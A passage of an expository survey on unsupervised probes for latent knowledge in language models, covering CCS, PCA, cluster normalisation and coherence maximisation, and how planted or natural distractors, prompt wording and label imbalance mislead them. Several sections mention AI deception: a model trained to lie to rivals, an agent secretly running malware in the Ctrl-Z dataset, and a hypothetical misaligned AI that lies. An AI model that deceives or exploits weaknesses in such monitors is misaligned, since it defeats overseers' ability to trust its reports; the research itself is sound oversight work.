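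The result may not hold for every model. One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* tried to reproduce it with Amazon product reviews and a different model. A probe could detect the name and the sentiment of the review with over 90% accuracy each, but its accuracy on their exclusive-or never exceeded 75%, the most it could reach without a direction for the combination. The commenter called these results preliminary. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

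The same discussion produced an explanation close to Varma's. If a model computes two features with some of the same components, each feature comes out slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. The resulting direction should carry little variance, and it did in Marks's experiments. It can still be prominent in the work of Farquhar and colleagues because they looked at differences within contrast pairs. The extra word cancels in those differences and normalisation has removed the answer word, so a feature that is minor in the activations can be the most prominent one left.

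Combinations of truth with another feature can also be prominent. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes in early layers mainly capture the kind of direction Vicidomini found, which reverses under negation and is therefore a product of truth and negation. A direction for truth in both affirmative and negated statements emerges only in later layers.

### An opinion that Alice states

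Few real datasets have random nouns at the end of every text, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distractor. The modified prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it gives her opinion, randomly positive or negative, and asks for the model's opinion. One text in each contrast pair then completes "I think it is" with "positive", and the other with "negative".

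On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. The CCS probes had split into two groups with the random words, but they did not here. The results were the same in Chinchilla's other layers, and broadly the same on the other datasets and in T5-11B. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, so Farquhar and colleagues used five, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." Even then, some of its CCS probes found the right answer.

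Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on the reviews and PCA 68%, compared with 85% for a supervised probe. Most CCS probes were close to chance, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion. In the other models they tested, her opinion often interfered with the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

The experiment does not establish that any probe detects what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the results fit a simpler feature equally well, which is whether the two sentiment words in a text (each "positive" or "negative") match. If we replace "Banana" with "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Shed" with "Alice thinks it is negative" in the table above, the product $ty$ is 1 when the words match and −1 when they don't. A probe for this match would predict Alice's opinion perfectly without representing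 Alice.

Varma also mentioned that the probe may only be detecting which word the model is about to predict, because the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat Alice's answer. He considered this a general problem for CCS, which was meant to recover the truth even when the model's output is misleading.

Which explanation is right affects how to improve the methods, because Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency conditions to rule out trivial distractors but not necessarily another agent's beliefs.

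### An opinion that Alice only implies

The third experiment never states Alice's opinion of the text being classified, so a probe cannot succeed by matching words. It uses texts from DBpedia, half of them about companies. The prompt shows Alice choosing between two topics for each of three example texts, then gives a fourth text for the probe to classify. In the default version, she answers all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company".

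Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign of each probe using only the texts that were not about companies. A probe that had learned Alice's opinion would therefore be accurate on those texts and wrong on the texts about companies, and would not look like a correct probe with its sign reversed.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they still did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept finding the correct topic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these methods were at risk too, because a plot of the leading components showed four distinct clusters that could be divided by either the correct answer or Alice's. But PCA and k-means select most directly for prominence, so their results suggest that truth was the more prominent feature in this case.

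The other models did not show Alice's influence. Under both prompts, T5-11B's probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. They were about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate under both prompts. The leading component of its activations tracked the correct choice, and the second tracked whether the topic was a company. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was largely luck that the components came in this order.

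Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on Mistral-7B. PCA classified all the company texts correctly with the modified prompt, and no CCS probe came close to consistently giving Alice's answers. The model's own accuracy on companies, however, fell from 96% to 39% with the modified prompt. The probes recovered the correct topic even though the model often answered as Alice would, which is what CCS was designed to do. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Chinchilla's probes behaved differently because Chinchilla is ten times larger and may represent Alice's opinion more clearly. None of these experiments compared models of different sizes from the same family, which would be the natural test.

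### Three wordings of the same question

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts without a planted distractor. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. The default prompt asks only this. A "literal" prompt first gives instructions to take questions literally, research them carefully and avoid common myths. A "professor" prompt says that a Professor Smith was given the same instructions and that the professor's responses follow. They took this text unchanged from earlier work on TruthfulQA, so they did not design it to produce an effect.

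On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt also helped, so the improvement didn't depend on the professor. T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt, and the differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the wording should not matter if a method detects knowledge, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the right wording.

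One could reply that an instruction to avoid myths changes what counts as a correct answer, or makes the model work it out more carefully. An experiment by Laurito and colleagues helps to separate these possibilities from a change in prominence. They considered TruthfulQA too ambiguous, and their results on it varied too much for any clear conclusion. They therefore used CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements with many common misconceptions, and got these accuracies on Mistral-7B:

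| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA probe | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

A supervised probe did equally well with all three wordings, so the right answers were about equally easy to read from the activations. The PCA probe gained 13 points, which suggests that the instructions made the right answers more prominent. Normalising by cluster changed almost nothing, since there was no distractor to remove. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that an unsupervised probe can miss truth just because of the prompt's wording, even when the activations contain it.

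### Agreement between CCS and PCA

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers CCS and PCA gave to individual questions. In every case, the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Since PCA has no consistency loss, they took this as evidence that the consistency loss has little effect, and that their results may apply to future methods with different motivations.

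The comparison supports less than that. Two independent methods with 80% accuracy would agree on

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

or 68% of questions. But if the same fifth of the questions is hard for both, they can agree on far more, even if both track truth as well as the activations allow. High agreement also does not require similar directions, and Fry and colleagues found that CCS and PCA probes usually point in quite different ones. Accuracy is better evidence that the consistency loss adds little. On Chinchilla, k-means did about as well as CCS, often with a higher average and always with less variation between seeds.

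### How confident they are and what would change their minds

The experiments with planted distractors show that unsupervised probes can learn the wrong feature, but not how often this happens when nobody plants one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that people using these probes would not always know about the distractors in their data. For example, some questions might begin with "What" and others with "Why", or a question's wording might rest on a conceptual confusion that nobody has noticed. Canavan and colleagues later studied the problem with more realistic data.

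They also looked for a distractor that the prompts did not state. They built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would find the beliefs of people with that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent, had low accuracy, and failed to generalise from the training statements to those used to interpret the probes. The researchers thought it likely that the probes had found no robust direction, and moderately likely that Chinchilla was too weak to detect the pattern or that their code had a bug.

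Most of them still put the probability that their hypothesis was right at 90% to 95%, and one put it at 75%, though each was less confident than before the experiment. The experiment could have failed for so many reasons that its failure is weak evidence either way. Because it failed, their only evidence that probes learn another agent's beliefs comes from prompts that describe Alice.

Five of the six researchers gave their credences in the companion post. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies. For the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency, the figure was 70%. Three developments would make them substantially more optimistic:

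- someone shows, from the workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates;
- someone proposes an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge;
- someone proposes an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered.

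Farquhar and colleagues found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently, but had tried and failed to turn this into something a probe could search for. One of their main disagreements with Burns and colleagues was over whether the model's own belief is among the truth-like features that Burns hoped to recover. They saw no evidence that it is, since a simulated person who is usually right would agree with the labels almost as often as the model's own belief would.

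## Whether truth outranks other features on realistic data

Farquhar and colleagues planted most of the distractors that misled their probes, so truth might still outrank other features in prompts that nobody has altered. Canavan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, political statements, comments from a news site and sequences of computer commands. In several of these cases, unsupervised methods found another feature instead of the right answer.

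### Models and methods

They used Llama 3.1, mostly the version with 8 billion parameters and sometimes the one with 70 billion, with no training beyond pretraining. Both are much weaker than current models. They compared CCS and PCA probes with two other kinds of method:

- Prompting methods read off the model's own preference for "True" or "False" as the next word. The simplest gives no examples. Bootstrapped prompting adds examples to the prompt, using the model's own earlier answers as labels, and repeats this for several rounds.
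- Easy-to-hard methods train a supervised probe on statements that people can easily label, in this case comparisons of two numbers, and then apply it to the harder task.

None of these methods received information about rival features or how many answers were "True". But Canavan and colleagues used labels both to choose each probe's sign and to pick the layer where CCS did best on unmodified mathematics problems. The features might rank differently in another layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that the depth at which truth becomes linearly readable depends on whether a task requires recalling facts or several steps of reasoning.

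### A professor's answer, extra punctuation and a change of tense

The mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each prompt contains a problem, two solutions written by language models, one of them correct, and a statement that the first is more correct than the second. One text of each contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False". Canavan and colleagues then picked one of the two solutions at random and favoured it with a cue. In one version, the cue is "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's number. In the other versions, they added exclamation marks and other punctuation to the solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

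Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor was present. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation changed, and within 2 when the tense changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that, of the three cues, the professor's agreement is the most salient to the model. They infer this from the drops in accuracy and do not report how much variance each cue accounts for.

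Unlike the other cues, the professor's answer is also evidence. Professors are usually right in ordinary text, so a good text predictor should take their answers into account. Suppose the model would assign the correct solution a probability of 70% without the professor's answer, and assigns professors an 80% chance of being right. If the professor names the wrong solution, the odds in favour of the correct one fall from 7:3 to 7:12, or 37%. A probe that reads the model's best estimate perfectly would then give the wrong verdict, even if no other feature outranked truth. Exclamation marks are a cleaner test of salience because they are not evidence about arithmetic, and they did much less damage.

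### Political statements and news comments

Two of the datasets needed no added cue. One of them, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues used two prompts with these statements, one asking whether the statement is left-wing and the other whether it is factually correct.

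When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's verdicts matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When it asked about correctness, nearly all methods' verdicts still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combine many principal components.

As with the random words, a match between political leaning and the answer word can satisfy the training objective as well as truth does. But the choice among tied probes cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's answers about correctness also followed political leaning when it was prompted without examples, which involves no probe. A model with 8 billion parameters may lack the information to tell whether most of these claims are true, and its answers may instead reflect how credible the speakers sound. The combined components did better, so the activations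 contained at least some information about correctness.

The Civil Comments dataset labels comments on news sites for toxicity, sexual explicitness and other attributes. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

Canavan and colleagues show that another feature can outrank truth without a planted distractor, and that naming the desired feature in the prompt may not prevent this. They chose features already known to cause trouble in language models, so their results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in data that wasn't selected for this purpose.

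A rival feature may also agree with truth most of the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) gives the example of a film review that reads "This movie makes a great doorstop." A probe might detect whether the answer word "positive" agrees with favourable words such as "great". It would be right about most reviews but wrong about this one, so its benchmark accuracy would hardly distinguish it from a probe that detects truth.

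### Questions without a right answer

Real data will also contain questions that a model cannot settle. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores. If $G$ stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions and $X$ for an equal mixture of both kinds of score, their measure of this is

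$$R = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

If half the solutions score 1 and half score −1, while the opinions cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, $R$ is 0.96. If solutions and opinions have the same distribution of scores, $R$ is 0.5. With the 70-billion-parameter model, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had an $R$ below 0.6.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly picked up whether a text came from the mathematics or the politics, the most prominent difference here, rather than whether it was true. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics but came to treat all liberal opinions as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such a stark mixture is unrealistic and makes failures like that of CCS more likely.

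### How the balance of answers changes the salience of truth

The salience of truth also depends on how many of the questions have the answer "Yes", even though every contrast pair contains one true and one false text. If most "Yes" texts are true, their average contains some of the truth feature, and normalisation removes that part.

Let $s_i$ be 1 if the right answer to question $i$ is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Suppose the two texts have projections of $a s_i$ and $-a s_i$ along the truth direction. If a fraction $p$ of the questions have the answer "Yes", the average of $s_i$ is $2p-1$. After normalisation, the difference between the two texts along this direction is

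$$2a\big(s_i - (2p-1)\big).$$

Its variance is

$$4a^2\big(1-(2p-1)^2\big) = 4a^2 \cdot 4p(1-p).$$

The factor $4p(1-p)$ is 1 for a balanced dataset and 0 if all the answers are the same. Now add a rival feature with projections of $r$ and $-r$ that is positive for the "Yes" text of half the questions. Its differences have a variance of $4r^2$, whatever $p$ is. If the two features are uncorrelated and have directions at right angles, the PCA probe prefers the rival once

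$$\frac{r}{a} > 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

| Questions with answer "Yes" | Variance of truth, relative to balanced data | Rival wins if its separation exceeds this share of truth's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The model represents truth the same way in every row and only the selection of questions differs, so it makes little sense to ask how salient truth is in a model without specifying a dataset.

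CCS can be even more sensitive to imbalance than PCA. At $p = 0.9$, the two texts of a "Yes" question have projections of only $0.2a$ and $-0.2a$ after normalisation, while those of a "No" question have $-1.8a$ and $1.8a$. If the probe's weights would give scores of 5 and −5 on balanced data and its constant is zero, nine questions in ten have scores of 1 and −1, and the average loss is about 0.065. A probe for a rival feature, with weights of the same norm, has a lower loss if that feature's separation is more than about 0.21 times truth's.

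Imbalance also lowers the accuracy of a probe that does find the truth direction, because it moves most questions closer to the threshold. If $a = 1$ and other influences add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each difference, a probe along the truth direction is almost always right on balanced data but only about 81% accurate at $p = 0.9$. However, the shift is the same for every question, so it doesn't change the ranking of questions by their differences or the AUC computed from that ranking. If the AUC also falls, training has probably found a worse direction.

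### Experiments with unbalanced data

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets. Angsten and Hays pointed out that balancing requires labels, so the method may not be fully unsupervised in practice. They repeated some of the original experiments, removing questions with one of the two answers to reach a chosen ratio. On the IMDb film reviews, CCS became considerably worse once the ratio reached 20 to 80. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text follows from another, this happened only once the ratio reached 10 to 90, and the decline was smaller. Both accuracy and AUC fell on the reviews, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the whole decline there.

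The decline on RTE may have been smaller because CCS started from a low level there, rather than because truth was more prominent. CCS averaged only 54% on this dataset when Schouten and Bloem tried it on Llama-2-7b.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions among the mathematics problems from 0% to 100%, using a simpler prompt with one solution for the model to judge true or false. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA probes did much worse than with balanced data, as the calculation predicts. When all were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as with balanced data. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, because normalisation should remove truth equally well in both cases.

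One possible explanation is that the relevant balance is that of the model's judgements, since a probe sees activations and not labels. Suppose the model represents 90% of the correct solutions as correct, but also 40% of the incorrect ones. Replacing $p$ with the share of solutions that the model represents as correct gives these values:

| Training solutions | Share the model represents as correct | Resulting factor $4p(1-p)$ |
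|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 0.36 |
| Half correct | 65% | 0.91 |
| All incorrect | 40% | 0.96 |

With these numbers, truth is slightly more salient in the incorrect solutions alone than in the balanced set. The shares are invented, but a researcher could test the explanation by measuring whether a supervised probe's scores vary more among incorrect solutions than among correct ones. If the explanation is right, truth would lose this salience among incorrect solutions in a stronger model that recognised nearly every mistake.

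The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of command sequences in which an AI agent does a system administrator's task, either honestly or while also trying to download and run malware. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method trained on the sequences reached an AUC above 0.75.

The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, below the 0.75 that CCS reached there on balanced data. The balance of the command sequences cannot affect the number-comparison probe, because it never trains on them.

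Performance on Ctrl-Z was low even with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same experiments, attribute this to salient features other than truth, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would separate them poorly. The task may still have been easier than a real one, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A probe could use that difference to tell them apart.

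Some tasks let us balance the answers without labels. If a prompt asks which of two solutions is better, shuffling their order makes each answer correct about half the time. This doesn't help when searching for rare attacks, because nearly every pair would be two safe sequences and the question would have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, and resampling the data to balance them. They warn that this could run into the other problems they describe. On LIAR, for example, the rough labels would mostly follow political leaning, so resampling would balance the wrong feature.

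### Normalising by cluster

The cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues is meant to remove a distractor without anyone having to identify it. They group the pairs by their average activations using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. They require at least five pairs per cluster and normalise each cluster separately. When testing the probe, they use the ordinary normalisation, because a new question might not belong to any of the clusters and they want a direction that works in the original activations.

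The method worked well against the random words. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 56% to 77%, but raised the accuracy of PCA only from 68% to 69%.

Canavan and colleagues tried the method on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement for either probe. This may be because clustering can only separate distractors that stand out in the averages. "Banana" and "Shed" are the same words every time and come at the end of the text. The professor gives a different number for every problem, and the distractor is whether this number agrees with the first solution. Differences between the problems may well stand out more in the averages, and the clusters would then not separate the problems where the professor's number agrees from those where it doesn't.

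Normalising by cluster can also remove part of the truth feature. Suppose a balanced dataset has two equal clusters, such as statements on two topics, and the answer is "Yes" for 90% of one and 10% of the other. The factor $4p(1-p)$ is 1 over the whole dataset but 0.36 within each cluster, so normalising by cluster removes nearly two thirds of the variance of truth. Even if right answers are divided at random, a cluster of only five pairs has the same answer throughout one time in 16, and normalisation then removes truth from it entirely.

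### Combining many components

Even if truth is not the most prominent feature, it may be the second or the tenth. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the first 128 or 256 principal components, or the same number of random directions, into one score. One version sets the sign of each component in turn. The component classifies the training questions and gets a weight of 1 if its answers match those of the ensemble so far on more than half of them, and −1 otherwise.

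Only ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they did follow toxicity on Civil Comments. Voting may be unreliable because principal components have uncorrelated scores on the training data by construction. Two such components typically agree on about half of the questions, so the vote gives little reason to choose one sign over the other.

The components with the most variance influence the combined score most. Canavan and colleagues scaled all the probes in an ensemble to the same variance to remove this advantage, but this lowered performance on the problems with the professor's answer. The result somewhat supports a weaker form of the salience view, in which the prominent directions carry more information about truth than the others, even if the most prominent one does not represent truth.

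Another version uses labels on easy questions to weight the components. Each component's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{AUC} - 0.5}{0.1}\right),$$

with the AUC measured on the comparisons of two numbers. A component with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, and a component with an AUC of 0.6 gets 2.7 times the weight.

Suppose the scores for political leaning vary four times as much as those for truth, and political leaning is useless for comparing numbers. Leaving aside the other components, if the truth component has an AUC of 0.9 on the easy questions, truth outweighs political leaning by 55 to 4. If the AUC is only 0.6, political leaning outweighs truth by 4 to 2.7. The method therefore depends on the model using much the same direction for truth in arithmetic and in politics.

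### Adding labels from easy questions

Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. The labels should then break the tie in favour of truth. The combined loss sometimes did better than either loss alone, but not reliably.

The labels can break the tie only if the rival varies in the labelled data. Write the probe's direction as

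$$\theta = \alpha\, t + \beta\, q,$$

where $t$ is the truth direction and $q$ is the direction of political leaning. Comparisons of numbers have no political leaning, so their activations hardly vary along $q$. The supervised loss then depends on $\alpha$ but barely on $\beta$. Only the CCS loss determines $\beta$, and it still rewards the more prominent feature. More labels of the same kind don't change this. Canavan and colleagues found similar performance on the mathematics problems with added cues when they trained the easy-to-hard probe on several easy datasets instead of one.

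A related problem arises when the rival feature does vary in the labelled data but always agrees with truth. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model should report a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to an opponent. In conversations with allies, the true bit is also the required answer, so labels from these conversations cannot determine which of the two a probe detects.

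He trained a version of Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, until it gave false answers to every rival in the test. A supervised probe fitted only on ally conversations then had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations in the final layer. It ranked almost all of them in reverse, as a probe for the required answer would. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, but they were fitted on about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the gain. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so these probes may only have detected a copy of it.

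The labelled examples therefore have to include cases where truth and the rival feature disagree, and we can only collect those cases if we suspect a particular rival. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes such test sets for three possible rivals, including the probability the model assigns to a statement. Probable statements tend to be true, so a probe can easily track probability instead of truth. To reverse this relationship, the prompt begins with a context that makes the false answer more probable than the true one.

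### Coherent labels and poems about the sun

A further approach is to require more consistency than a contrast pair provides. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. For a dataset $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

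The first part measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the others as examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search typically starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It always accepts a change that raises $U$ and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

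A model trained on the resulting labels was 77.0% accurate on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA. Training on correct labels gave 78.1% and 92.0%.

These benchmarks may be easy for methods that rely on truth being salient. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that simple methods such as bootstrapped prompting came close to the same accuracy. They note that their training sets were roughly balanced, that no common feature was more salient than the right answer, and that every question had an objective answer. When they ran the original coherence code on Alpaca, where the task is to judge an assistant's responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also built a probe based on mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS. They concluded that, for a probe, mutual predictability is another way of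 maximising the margin, much like the confidence loss.

Coherence maximisation did no better than guessing on a task its developers expected it to fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They asked the model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, only which poem was better. They concluded that the method can elicit a concept only if the concept is salient to the model.

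The labels that follow the sun rule may nevertheless score well on $U$. They contain no contradictions, and a model that sees many of them in its prompt could probably work out the rule and predict the rest. But labels that always prefer the longer poem, or the one that comes first alphabetically, may score well for the same reasons. The objective doesn't favor the sun rule over these others, so there is no particular reason to expect a search that starts from eight random labels to end at the sun rule.

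*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the preference behind such methods as a preference for simplicity. It proves that optimising coherence is equivalent to favouring labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. The more probable a rule is under the model, the fewer bits it takes to specify. On this account, the labels come from what the model learned in pretraining, and the method works if the right answers are among the patterns that are probable under the model with the given prompt.

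A preference for the sun is an extreme case, since no model could infer it from the prompt. The results on LIAR are more worrying, because the prompt there includes an explicit question about whether a statement is factually correct. Bootstrapped prompting nearly matches coherence maximisation on the standard benchmarks, but on LIAR it still followed political leaning.

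## Whether a model's own beliefs can be told from other truth-like features

A probe can avoid every distractor and still track the wrong truth-like feature. A model may represent whether a statement is true, whether a person would call it true, and whether a described character believes it. All three flip when the statement is negated, so the CCS loss does not distinguish between them. Burns expected future models to represent only a few such features, few enough to examine one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many.

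### Burns's four hypotheses

In the online post that drew Christiano's comment about simplicity, Burns made four predictions about a future language model that knows more than people do:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Keeping track of whether a statement is true helps it predict text, and so does keeping track of whether a person would think so. Tracking what Bill Gates in particular would think rarely helps, unless the prompt asks for it.
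2. A method like CCS can find all of these features, for example by searching for one low-loss probe after another and requiring each to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. One of the features is the model's own belief.
4. The little information still needed to pick it out can also come from unsupervised methods.

Choosing among $m$ candidates takes $\log_2 m$ bits of information. Burns imagined one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, but thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

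In the simplest case, the two candidates are the model's belief and what a human would say. Burns proposed comparing them on questions that only the model can answer. The probe for what a human would say should give about 0.5 on these, while the probe for the model's belief should give values near 0 or 1. The questions must be ones that people admit they can't answer, because a common misconception would push the first probe towards 0 or 1 too.

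The test also requires that an output near 0.5 reflects ignorance. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) measured the CCS loss on held-out questions. The loss was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every text. The probes often classified both texts of a pair as true, or both as false. If a probe outputs 0.95 for both the "Yes" text and the "No" text, its averaged verdict is 0.5, the same as for a probe that tracks the beliefs of a person who doesn't know the answer. Anyone applying Burns's test would therefore have to check the two outputs separately.

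Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. That system lies whenever its answer differs from the model's belief. To simulate a deliberate liar, the model probably has to represent when the liar is lying. Burns therefore expected these differences to be easier to predict from the representations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest answers.

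### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger tried a search much like the one in the second hypothesis, using recursive CCS, an idea from the researcher Nora Belrose. Recursive CCS trains a series of probes, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%.

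Choosing one of 20 probes takes about 4.3 bits. Roger argued that the choice takes at least 20 bits, because combinations of these probes are often good candidates too. If a combination can include or leave out each of the 20 probes, there are $2^{20}$ possibilities, or about a million.

Burns replied that he cared about how many of the directions were functionally different. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can pass between them and classify the texts the same way. If twenty probes gave the same answer to every question, there would be no need to choose between them, however much their directions differed.

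The first two probes, with 92% and 91% accuracy, can disagree on at most 17% of the yes-no questions, because they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. But people can answer these questions, so the correct answer is nearly always what a person would say. Two probes could agree on all of these questions and still differ on the ones in Burns's test.

### One feature spread over several coordinates

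In a comment on Roger's post, Alex Mennen explained how a single feature can support many orthogonal probes. Suppose activations have four coordinates, and each coordinate is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Four probes that each read one coordinate are orthogonal, and each is 97.7% accurate. Their scores have a correlation of 0.8 because they all measure the same feature. The average of the coordinates is more than 99.99% accurate, and subtracting it from every coordinate removes all information about truth.

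Ranking by variance handles this case well. The variance is 4.25 along the direction of the average and 0.25 along each of the three perpendicular directions. PCA therefore finds one prominent component with 85% of the variance, whereas recursive CCS might find four probes.

The example also shows why removing one good probe may do little harm. If a probe's direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the truth direction, removing it leaves a fraction

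$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

of the separation between true and false texts. A probe that reads one of the four coordinates has $c = 0.5$, so 87% of the separation remains. A fall from 92% to 91% is about what we would expect if the first probe had captured part of a single feature. Nothing in the CCS loss requires it to capture the rest. Supervised probes trained by logistic regression left about as much behind in Roger's experiments.

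Burns proposed looking for uncorrelated probes, a stricter condition than requiring them to be at right angles. In the example, any probe whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the first coordinate is at most about 66% accurate. A search with that condition would therefore have found little after the first probe.

### Removing the difference between the averages

Roger also found a direction whose removal does erase information about truth. He subtracted the average activation of the false texts from that of the true texts, then removed all variation along the resulting direction. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature.

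For the supervised probe, however, the result follows from a theorem that holds however many features there are. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant output exactly when all classes have the same average activation. One half of the proof takes a single step. For a loss $L$ that is convex in the probe's score, such as that of logistic regression, the average loss over the texts with label $z$ is at least the loss at their average activation $\mu_z$:

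$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta\cdot x + b,\, z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; L(\theta\cdot\mu_z + b,\, z).$$

If $\mu_z$ is the same for true and false texts, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every text the same score. Removing the direction of the difference between the two averages makes the averages equal. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that, with two classes, removing any other single direction does not.

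Two distinct truth-like features behave in the same way. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and another is 1 for texts some agent believes are true and −1 for texts it believes are false. The agent is right about 80% of texts. The averages are then (1, 0.6) for true texts and (−1, −0.6) for false ones. Removing the direction (1, 0.6) leaves only the agent's coordinate minus 0.6 times the truth coordinate. For true texts, this is 0.4 in 80% of cases and −1.6 in the other 20%. False texts have the opposite values. Both groups average to zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from what remains, even though the activations contained two different features.

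The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. In this example, a probe that calls positive values true is still right 80% of the time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which introduced this way of removing a feature, warns that a few outliers can shift an average and leave information behind. The theorem doesn't cover CCS either, and a CCS probe could find the remaining direction in the example. Roger's CCS probes also fell to 50%, which is therefore evidence against a second clean feature like this one, but only slight evidence, because the probes may have found something unrelated to truth.

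### The beliefs of simulated agents

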